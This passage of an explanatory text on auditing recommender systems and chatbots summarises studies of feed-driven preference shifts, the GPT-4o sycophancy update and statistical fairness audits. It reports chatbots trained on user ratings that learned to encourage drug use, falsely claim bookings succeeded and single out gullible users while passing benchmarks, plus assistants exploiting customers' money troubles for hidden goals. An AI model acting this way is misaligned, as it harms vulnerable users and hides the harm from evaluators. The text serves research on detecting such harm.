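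*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for companies to estimate a recommender's influence on its users. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices. It then uses past records of what users saw and chose to train a model of how their preferences change. The company can use this model to simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a different recommender.

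As a baseline, Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks items at random, and they call the changes that occur under it "natural" preference shifts. They then compare two values for the items that users chose under the real recommender:

distance = sum over time of (value to users as they are now − value to users as they would have been under the baseline)

The distance is large if people enjoy what the recommender gives them but would not have enjoyed it if their tastes had developed under the baseline.

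The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they knew. They built the simulation so that people with certain tastes made more predictable choices, which allowed a recommender to get more engagement from them. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
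|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement scored highest when judged by users' current preferences and lowest when judged by the other two. It had shifted users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, much as the streaming service's best model made fans easier to predict. The recommender trained for immediate engagement also shifted preferences, though less, so a shift in tastes does not by itself show that a system planned ahead to cause it.

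Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing people's tastes benefits the recommender, so the results don't show how often real recommenders change them. The method also needs large numbers of users' histories, preferably from several different recommenders. An outsider with black-box access has none, and can't use sock puppets instead because they have no tastes to change.

Outsiders can still run experiments on real people, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X. Seven weeks of the algorithmic feed changed which accounts people followed and moved some of their political opinions, so the feed did more than reflect existing tastes. But an experiment that finds no effect does not rule out changes in taste over several years, or effects that reach the comparison group through posts by people who use the algorithmic feed.

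Small effects are hard to detect too. Suppose that 1,000 users of the invented feed see a fixed mix of posts for a year, regardless of what they click. At the end, 5% of them are in the group that clicks angry posts, compared with 6% of 1,000 ordinary users. The feed's response to clicks would seem to account for 1 of the 4 percentage points by which that group grew, but the margin of error is 2 points. Even with about 4,000 users in each sample, the margin would be 1 point, as large as the apparent effect.

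The answer also depends on the fixed mix. If it is random, with calm and angry posts equally common, half of what everyone sees will be angry, far more than the ordinary feed shows the 98. If seeing angry posts gives people a taste for them, the random mix may create more of that taste than the ordinary feed does, making the ordinary feed look protective. The same feed may look harmful compared with a mix of only calm posts. The data can't establish which mix shows how people's tastes would have developed without the feed's influence.

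## Chatbots trained on user ratings and harm to a small group

The invented feed can only choose among posts that people have already written, but a chatbot composes a new answer for each user. Developers have good reasons to train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since users supply them for free and the ratings could help a chatbot adapt to each person. But the chatbot may also learn to give bad advice to the people who rate such advice highly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training chatbots on ratings from simulated users.

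### Training on simulated ratings

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it talked to simulated users. In most settings, a second copy of the same model played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to give more answers like those with a thumbs up and fewer like those with a thumbs down, then used the updated version in the next round.

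They did this in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What earns high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted to gamble, take drugs, steal or the like | Encouragement | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails, which the user can't see | Not mentioning the failure | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
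| Advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, because it turns out to be pleasant | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user asks about a political topic and hints at an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same pattern appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A different training method gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

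### Singling out 2% of users

In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. This is implausible for the therapy setting, where many people would prefer honest advice, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Only "gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. Each conversation opened with notes on the user's name, age, job, problem and character, presented as the chatbot's memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

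Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a version trained on 10% gameable users, changing the notes about a user was enough to switch the chatbot between the two behaviours. In one example, a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small dose would get him through the working week. The chatbot recommends it if the notes describe him as overly dependent on its guidance, but advises against it if they describe him as willing to examine what his addiction does to his family.

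The chatbot targets the small group for the same reason that the invented feed shows angry posts to 2 users in 100. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and rate a harmful answer 9 and a good one 4, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. If the chatbot treats all users alike, good answers get an average rating of 7.92 and harmful ones 2.14. But if it can recognise the gameable users and gives harmful answers only to them, the average rises to 8.02.

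The chatbot doesn't need to recognise gameable users perfectly. With these ratings, a harmful answer raises its expected rating whenever the chance that the user is gameable is above 6/11, or about 55%. With only 2% of users gameable, a cue has to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance to that level.

The chatbot can also learn to target users from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up experiment, the notes differed only in hinting at a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had from descriptions of character, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more cautious. In another version, there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer the type of user from the conversation. It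 behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

Targeting was easier in the follow-ups because half of their users were gameable. At that proportion, and with the ratings above, a harmful answer becomes worthwhile when a cue is only 1.2 times as common among gameable users as among other users. The experiments therefore don't establish that a chatbot would learn from such faint cues if only 2% of users were gameable.

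### Why the standard tests showed no change

Williams and colleagues tested the trained chatbots on three public benchmarks. Two measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The first uses 1,070 quiz questions to test whether a chatbot changes its response when the user suggests an answer. The second uses 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions to test whether a chatbot's comments become kinder when the user claims to have written the work. The third measures toxic language in the chatbots' completions of 400 unfinished sentences.

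Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same on the benchmarks as before training. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. None of the benchmark prompts included notes about a vulnerable user, so they would not trigger the harmful behaviour. If the 1,070 quiz questions had instead been therapy conversations with randomly chosen users, and 80% of the answers to the gameable 2% had been harmful, the test would have found about 17 harmful answers.

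The chatbots' harmful behaviour carried over to problems they had not seen in training, and sometimes to other settings. For example, a chatbot trained to give bad advice also lied about bookings.

The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by mixing in standard safety data, which consist of pairs of better and worse answers. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained harmful. Its benchmark scores improved, however, so a company that looked only at the scores would have concluded that the safety training had worked. This probably happened because ordinary safety examples resemble benchmark prompts much more than they resemble conversations with a vulnerable user. The chatbot could learn to behave better on such prompts without unlearning its response to the notes.

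Another remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage them instead, a form of deception the filter was worse at catching. In the therapy setting, the borderline conversations that got through were enough to teach the chatbot to encourage harmful behaviour.

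Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have settled the matter either. When the researchers had it write out its reasons before answering, those reasons almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### How far the experiment applies

All the users were simulated. The researchers judged that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to real users would be very costly and might be unethical. They also admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that reliably turn out well. Training on only the highest and lowest ratings also gave the chatbot a cleaner signal than real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would, since many people never rate an answer and others do so carelessly. In the main 2% experiment, the notes made it nearly explicit which users were gameable. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and attempts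 to train over conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable to show whether longer planning makes manipulation worse.

The experiment is strong evidence that training on ratings can produce targeted harm without anyone intending it, but it provides almost no information about how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

### A harmed group that no demographic category describes

If 2% of users are gameable and 80% of a chatbot's answers to them are harmful, the overall rate of harm is 1.6%. An auditor who breaks the results down by gender or age may do no better than one who looks only at the total. If gameable users are equally common among men and women, both groups have a rate of 1.6% and the statistical parity gap is zero. Even if 3% of older users and 1% of younger ones are gameable, the rates are 2.4% and 0.8%. That gap of 1.6 percentage points is well within the 5 points allowed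 by the test in the audit of the invented feed.

An auditor who compared groups by satisfaction might conclude that the chatbot served gameable users especially well, because they give harmful answers high ratings. The small group in the invented feed gives angry posts 2 out of 5, so an auditor can discover that problem by asking them. For the chatbot, the auditor needs some other measure of harm, such as what happens to users later or the judgement of someone who reads the answers.

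Evaluators also need to know about the user to judge whether an answer is harmful. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without information about the user, it rated the answers about 5 out of 7, or "safe". Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Adding to the question the details that people said they would be likely to mention did not eliminate the difference. The researchers did not check the ratings against a large set of human judgements, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues measured harm, their judge often failed to count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it had information showing that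 the user was gullible.

An auditor can look for targeting by sending the same message with different notes about the user. This works only if the auditor thinks of the right notes, and few would think to mention a favourite colour. Automated investigators can try many more variations than a person can. An auditor with access to logs can instead find the harmful answers first and then look for what their recipients have in common.

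### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case of user ratings causing problems in a commercial chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI said had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

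OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, used newer data and made changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

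An added signal can change a model's behaviour without being the largest part of its reward. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and gets a thumbs up 60% of the time, while a flattering one scores 7 and gets a thumbs up 80% of the time. If the total reward is the main score plus *w* times the thumbs-up percentage, the flattering answer gets the higher reward when *w* is above 0.05. At *w* = 0.05, the ratings contribute only 3 points to the frank answer's total of 11. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

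OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

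The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the company had just added to training. If training teaches a model to win approval with flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval. Breaking the results down by group would not have fixed this, since the people who got the worst advice may have liked it.

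OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It planned to let users opt in to early trials to give feedback, and to publish fuller notes on what each update changes.

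The case supports the idea that user ratings can push a commercial chatbot towards sycophancy, although OpenAI changed several things at once and can't say how much the ratings contributed. It isn't evidence of targeting. The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within days, but a change that affected only 2% of users might not have shown up in its overall figures.

### What memory adds

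OpenAI also reported that a chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with 38 students at American colleges, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile that summarised those conversations:

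| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

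In three of the models, the memory profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised, possibly because it came with an instruction to personalise the answer. A test without user history would have ranked Gemini the least sycophantic of the five models, but with a memory profile it was sycophantic about three-quarters of the time. Gender and political views had no significant effect, but with 38 participants the study could easily have missed a modest one.

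In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 14 models, using invented users and 3,298 messages written to invite agreement that the facts didn't justify. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of unjustified agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Adding someone else's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase.

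They also broke the results down by how open the user seemed to disagreement. Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages that showed little openness and 14% of those that showed a lot. This disaggregated evaluation by behaviour found a 20-point gap that a breakdown by age or gender might have missed.

Neither study shows that training on ratings caused the effect. A chatbot can also target vulnerable people to meet a goal someone has given it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option the model would not normally recommend. In one example, an airline's assistant urges a customer who is short of money to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund, and uses the customer's lack of money as an argument for the voucher. Twelve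 of the models used customers' distress or money troubles in this way.

The researchers paired each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Across nine open models, mentioning money troubles raised the exploitation rate by 10.4 percentage points more than the opposite statement did, and mentioning distress raised it by 6.7 points. But customers who said they understood little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know a lot, so an auditor can't assume that every apparent weakness increases exploitation. When the company told its assistant to hide the goal, a program trained on openly stated goals could barely distinguish, from the conversation, pushes that came from the company's instructions from those that came from the model itself.

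### What real users reward

Anthropic's records of conversations with its chatbot Claude provide the nearest thing to a test of the 2% experiment on real people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a program to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs or take over their value judgements or personal decisions. Severe risks of distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000, and signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300.

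In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. Users therefore seem to penalise harm that they notice before rating, but not harm that they don't recognise. This evidence is limited because only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer.

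Anthropic doesn't train directly on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Developers commonly train a separate preference model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as a reward. When Sharma and colleagues used such a model to select from up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, the rate of risky answers neither fell nor substantially rose. This result is less worrying than the one for raw ratings, but the preference model did not protect users from risky answers.

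Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak general preference for agreement in three large datasets of human choices between answers. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 36% of the time and less agreeable 25% of the time. In the most recent dataset, Community Alignment, the two figures were almost equal. Much of the preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. These findings count against the explanation that people usually reward flattery, but targeting a small group doesn't require most people to reward it. The results also varied with who was choosing. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's participants slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

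A few people's ratings can also affect everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information.

### Testing on real conversations

Tests can get the user history they lack from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI has tried on its GPT-5 models. Marcus Williams and his co-author Micah Carroll also led the 2024 experiment. The researchers randomly sample conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Vulnerable users should appear in the test about as often as they do in the sampled traffic.

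The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between releases, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. Its estimates of the rates were less dependable. In the worst case, it predicted that a behaviour would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

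If 80% of the answers to 2% of users were harmful, there would be about 1,600 harmful answers per 100,000, far above the method's detection limit, which the researchers set at about 3. But the checking model would have to recognise them as harmful, which is difficult when the harm depends on who is asking. Someone would also have to sort the harmful answers by user to discover that they all went to the same small group. Outsiders can apply the method to public collections of chats, where the researchers found it weaker but still informative. Those collections are unlikely to include the information a company's chatbot has stored about each user, which contained the chatbot's cue in the 2% experiment.

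## Statistical guarantees when the model changes

A developer can test a new chatbot on old conversations before releasing it, but an outside auditor often learns of an update only afterwards, if at all. The auditor can try to design an audit whose result still holds after the update, or keep testing and raise an alarm if the system starts to treat groups differently.

### Audits that survive a change of model

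In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a company that answers an auditor's queries honestly and then switches to another model, perhaps a more profitable one. They assume that the company has to keep giving the same answers to the audit's queries, and that the auditor knows the population and the general type of model the company uses.

Usually many models of that type agree with all the audited answers. An audit is manipulation-proof if the statistical parity gap of every one of them is close to the auditor's estimate:

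|gap of h − estimate| ≤ ε, for every model h that agrees with the audited answers

An accurate audit may not be manipulation-proof. In a simple variant of Yan and Zhang's example, a lender approves every applicant from group A and uses a type of model that could produce any combination of decisions on the 1,000 applicants from group B. The auditor asks about 400 random applicants from group B and finds that the lender approves half. The estimated gap of 50 percentage points is accurate to within about 5 points. But the lender could switch to a model that keeps those 400 decisions and changes any of the other 600, which could put the gap anywhere from 20 to 80 points. To guarantee an estimate within 5 points, the auditor would have to ask about 900 applicants, so that the remaining 100 could vary the gap by only 10 points in total.

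The auditor needs fewer queries if the type of model is less flexible. If the lender approves everyone above some credit score, and there are 1,000 possible cut-offs, the auditor can find the right one with ten well-chosen queries, halving the possibilities each time. Yan and Zhang describe a general procedure that picks each query to minimise the number still needed in the worst case. No deterministic method can guarantee an answer with fewer queries, but working out which query to send is infeasible for large classes of models, so they also give a more practical method that needs somewhat more queries.

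In both examples, the guarantee leaves the lender little room to update its model. The lender has to keep 900 of its 1,000 decisions about group B in one example and its cut-off in the other. It can't even approve one audited applicant from group B in place of another, although that would leave the gap unchanged. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, argue that the condition effectively rules out meaningful updates. This is a little too strong in general, because Yan and Zhang's procedure stops once it has determined the gap, which may take fewer queries than identifying the model. But the difference is small for flexible models.

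Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a type of model can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing queries does better than random sampling. The range of gaps that remain possible after the audit is

range = 2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

on a scale where the gap runs from −1 to 1. An auditor who has asked about 10% of each group is left with a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2. In experiments on three datasets, Godinot and colleagues audited a random 10% of each dataset and found that the range grew with the flexibility of the model. For the most flexible models it came close to 2 on two of the datasets.

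The company has to keep its audited answers only because the auditor could repeat the queries and notice a change. The auditor can't do this on a personalised feed, so the company is not bound to keep its answers there.

### Declaring the possible updates

Ajarra and Basu let the company change its audited answers as long as the gap stays the same. The auditor doesn't need to know what type of model the company uses now, but receives a random sample of cases with the model's outputs. The company also declares which models it may move to, a set that Ajarra and Basu call the strategic class. The auditor's task is to find the prospect class, the part of that set that would preserve the gap:

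prospect class = all declared models whose gap is within ε of the current gap

If no declared model can match the current gap, the target is the nearest gap that one of them can reach.

Suppose that the invented feed still shows everyone calm posts, and the company declares four policies that it might use next:

| Declared policy | Angry posts shown to the 98 | Angry posts shown to the 2 | Gap | In the prospect class? |
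|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm posts for everyone | 0% | 0% | 0 | Yes |
| A random 10% of posts are angry | 10% | 10% | 0 | Yes |
| Angry posts for everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | Yes |
| Whichever kind each user clicks more | 0% | 100% | 100 points | No |

A class is weakly auditable if an auditor with a large enough sample can reliably find one declared model that preserves the gap, such as calm posts for everyone. It is strongly auditable if the auditor can reliably find all such models and no others, which here are the first three policies. An update that preserves the gap can still be bad, as with the third policy, which would lower everybody's average rating to 2 out of 5.

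Any finite class is auditable in both senses. For weak auditing of N declared models, the required number of observations is of the order of

(18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ)

where δ is the chance that the audit fails. With 1,000 models, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 86,000. Doubling the number of models adds only about 5,000 observations, but halving the tolerance quadruples the total.

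Most types of model have parameters that can take any value, so the class is infinite and the auditor needs another measure of its size. The usual one in learning theory is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane into "yes" and "no", it is 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of three suitably placed points but not all sixteen labellings of any four points.

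An auditor who cares only about the gap can ignore some of these distinctions. If two of the three points are women and one is a man, the eight labellings produce only five different gaps between the women's and the man's rate of "yes": −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Ajarra and Basu's SP dimension (for statistical parity) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct group patterns, here log₂5, or about 2.3. Their general formula for that number also gives 5 in this case. But for one woman and one man it gives 2, although the gap can be −1, 0 or 1, so the definition seems less settled than the first example suggests.

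Their main theorem is that a class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, but the number of observations needed still grows much as it does for learning a model, roughly as the dimension divided by ε². Classes with an infinite VC dimension are not auditable in either sense. Real neural networks have a finite number of weights, so this result does not apply to them, but auditing them can still be impractical. With an SP dimension of one million and a tolerance of 5 points, the audit would need around 400 million observations, ignoring constants. The auditor could still measure the current model's gap from a modest random sample, but could not guarantee that a replacement would preserve it.

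Strong auditing of an infinite class is harder still, since the auditor can't list every model. Ajarra and Basu instead draw models from the class at random and estimate the share that preserves the gap, which they call the prospect ratio. For the feed's four policies, this ratio is three-quarters. It depends on how the auditor draws the models, a choice Ajarra and Basu describe as largely arbitrary.

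They tested the method on the COMPAS data and on records of school students' performance. In both tests, a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, stood in for the company's current system, and the declared update was either a small neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 observations, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the students. The estimated prospect ratio was off by at most half a percentage point. The paper reports that errors for models in the prospect class stayed below its tolerance of 0.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with the errors of 2.3 and 0.8 unless those measure something else. The experiments show that the calculation is feasible for small models and fixed datasets, but they didn't involve a system that learns from its users.

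### Honest owners and fixed populations

The guarantee covers only the updates that the company declares. A company that retrains on clicks can't list the resulting models in advance, because they depend on clicks that haven't happened yet. It could declare every model its training procedure might produce, but that class may be too large to audit. It could also deploy models outside the class it declared.

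A later paper by Ajarra and Basu, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), allows for some dishonesty by the model's owner during the audit. Its method compares people from different groups directly, without reconstructing the model, and can handle more than two groups. The owner may falsify answers to hide a disparity, and may choose when to do so based on how the audit is going, but the guarantee holds only if the chance of falsifying any one comparison stays below one half.

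Ajarra and Basu's framework for updates also assumes that the population stays fixed. Suppose the company declares that it will show angry posts to anyone who clicks them more than 12% of the time. When the auditor checks, 2% of younger users and 2% of older users qualify, so the gap between the age groups is zero and the policy belongs to the prospect class. A year later, the feed has led younger users to click angry posts more often, and 10% of them qualify, while the share of older users is still 2%. The gap is now 8 percentage points, although the company still follows the rule it declared.

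This same dependence of data on the model underlies performative prediction, and it limits what any audit of a declared policy can guarantee. Ajarra and Basu suggest that their framework suits large language models because companies update them so often. Frequent updates do make such a guarantee more useful, but language models are also extremely flexible, and people change how they use them.

### Betting that the groups differ

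An auditor who can't predict the next model can instead keep testing the current one. Repeating an ordinary significance test every day doesn't work, because false alarms add up over time as they do across many groups. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets.

An imaginary gambler suspects that the system treats two groups differently and starts with a stake of 1. The auditor repeatedly picks one user from each group and records the difference *d* between the outputs they receive, each on a scale from 0 to 1. After each pair,

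new stake = old stake × (1 + λd)

The gambler must choose λ, a number between −1 and 1, before seeing the pair. Its size sets how much the gambler risks, and its sign shows which group the gambler expects to get the higher output.

If the system treats both groups alike on average, *d* averages zero and the expected stake stays at 1, whatever the betting strategy. The stake can't become negative, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole audit, no matter how often they look or when they stop.

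For the invented feed, let the output be 1 for an angry post and 0 for a calm one, and set λ to 0.5. Before the update, everyone sees calm posts, apart from the trial posts, which the auditor leaves out, so each *d* is zero and the stake stays at 1. After the update, the user from the small group sees an angry post and the other user sees a calm one, so each pair multiplies the stake by 1.5. The stake reaches 17.1 after seven pairs and 25.6 after eight, when the auditor raises the alarm.

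Real audits take longer than this example, partly because the gambler here guessed the right direction. With λ = −0.5, the stake would have halved with each pair. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that starts λ at zero and adjusts it after each result, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5, so it would need at least nine pairs here. Noise adds a longer delay. If the feed showed the small group 30% angry posts and everyone else 10%, the alarm would take about 50 pairs with λ fixed at 0.5. With 10% and 5%, it would take more than 300 pairs even with the best fixed λ.

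The betting test allows both the model and the population to change while it runs, which is its main advantage for a feedback-driven system. The auditor doesn't need to know the type of model or any planned updates, because the test concerns only whether the two groups receive the same output on average at each moment. In an experiment on census data, Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for 400 steps and then replaced it with an unfair one. The betting test stayed within its guaranteed false alarm rate and generally detected the change sooner than repeated conventional tests corrected for multiple testing. Without the correction, the conventional tests produced a very large number of false alarms.

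An alarm is evidence that the system treated the groups differently at some point, but it doesn't identify the cause. The absence of an alarm proves even less, because Chugg and colleagues guarantee detection only if the gap eventually opens and stays open. If the two users in the invented feed quit after the auditor has tested five pairs, the stake stops at 7.6 and the alarm never sounds.

### Small gaps and late changes

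Auditors often want to allow a small gap, such as the 5 points in the test of the invented feed. Chugg and colleagues subtract this tolerance from *d* and place two bets, one for each direction. Each bet's alarm level doubles to 40 to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. With λ = 0.5, a pair after the feed's update multiplies the winning stake by 1.475, and the alarm comes after ten pairs.

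However, the same bet loses a little whenever the groups receive the same output. Each pair before the update multiplies the stake by 0.975, so after 100 such pairs it has fallen to 0.08, and the alarm then takes 17 pairs instead of ten. Adjusting λ reduces these losses. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) develop another solution in *E-detectors*. They start a new bet at every step and combine the bets, so that one placed just after the update carries no earlier losses. The guarantee then limits how often false alarms occur in the long run, rather than the chance of ever having one. An auditor who monitors a feed for years has to balance that frequency against the delay in detecting a real change, the two performance measures that *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) sets out.

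A gap just above the tolerance can take a very long time to detect. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, used a related test that can end in a finding of compliance, a finding of violation or no conclusion. They tested models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with a tolerance of 5 points between men and women and at most 4,000 queries:

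| Gap in the rate of "yes" predictions | Average number of queries | Runs that found the violation | Inconclusive runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |

When the researchers compared only people who actually earned more than $50,000, one model had a gap of 7.5 points, and 80% of the runs were inconclusive. The models stayed fixed throughout, and the researchers don't claim exact error rates for their stopping rule. A company that updates its feed every few weeks might well replace the policy before such a test reached a conclusion.

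Some auditors may prefer a running estimate of the gap rather than an alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update an estimate and its margin of error after every event. The method assumes the system behaves as a Markov chain, in which the chances of the next event depend only on the present state, but retraining would change those chances.

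### Finding the group while betting

Eight pairs are enough for the invented feed only because the auditor knows who belongs to the small group. Some labelling mistakes just slow the test down. If the auditor relies on the 95%-accurate program described earlier, only 28% of the people it selects belong to the group, so the alarm takes about 29 pairs on average. But if the auditor compares older with younger users, and the small group is equally common at every age, *d* averages zero, so more data won't help.

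*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor change which group to bet against after any observation without invalidating the result. The audit tests the claim that the system performs well enough for every group above a minimum size. Suppose the standard is that at least 80% of each group are satisfied with what they see, and the auditor suspects that the true figure for some group is 60%. Each dissatisfied member multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each satisfied member multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Five dissatisfied members in a row take the stake from 1 to 32, which is enough for an alarm. In some of the paper's experiments, about 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

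A second bet tests whether the auditor's search will eventually settle on a group that the system fails. The system passes if the evidence against this becomes strong enough. Zhou and colleagues show that passing certifies the system only for groups above a minimum size, and only if the auditor's search method would find a failing group whenever one existed. An auditor who searched the invented feed by age and gender could pass it without ever testing people who click posts they dislike as a group. The method also assumes that the quality of the system's responses to a given input doesn't change over time, which makes it less flexible than Chugg and colleagues' test.

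For chatbots, an auditor can bet on a difference between model versions instead of between groups. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) sends each new prompt to both an old and a new model, scores the answers for a behaviour such as toxicity, and uses a small neural network to place the bets. The test allows for small changes and raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. It can only detect changes that the prompts bring out, so it could miss harm to a small group, as the benchmarks did in the 2% experiment. It also requires access to the old version, which a company may withdraw on the day it releases the new one.

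## Records, deeper access and repeated audits

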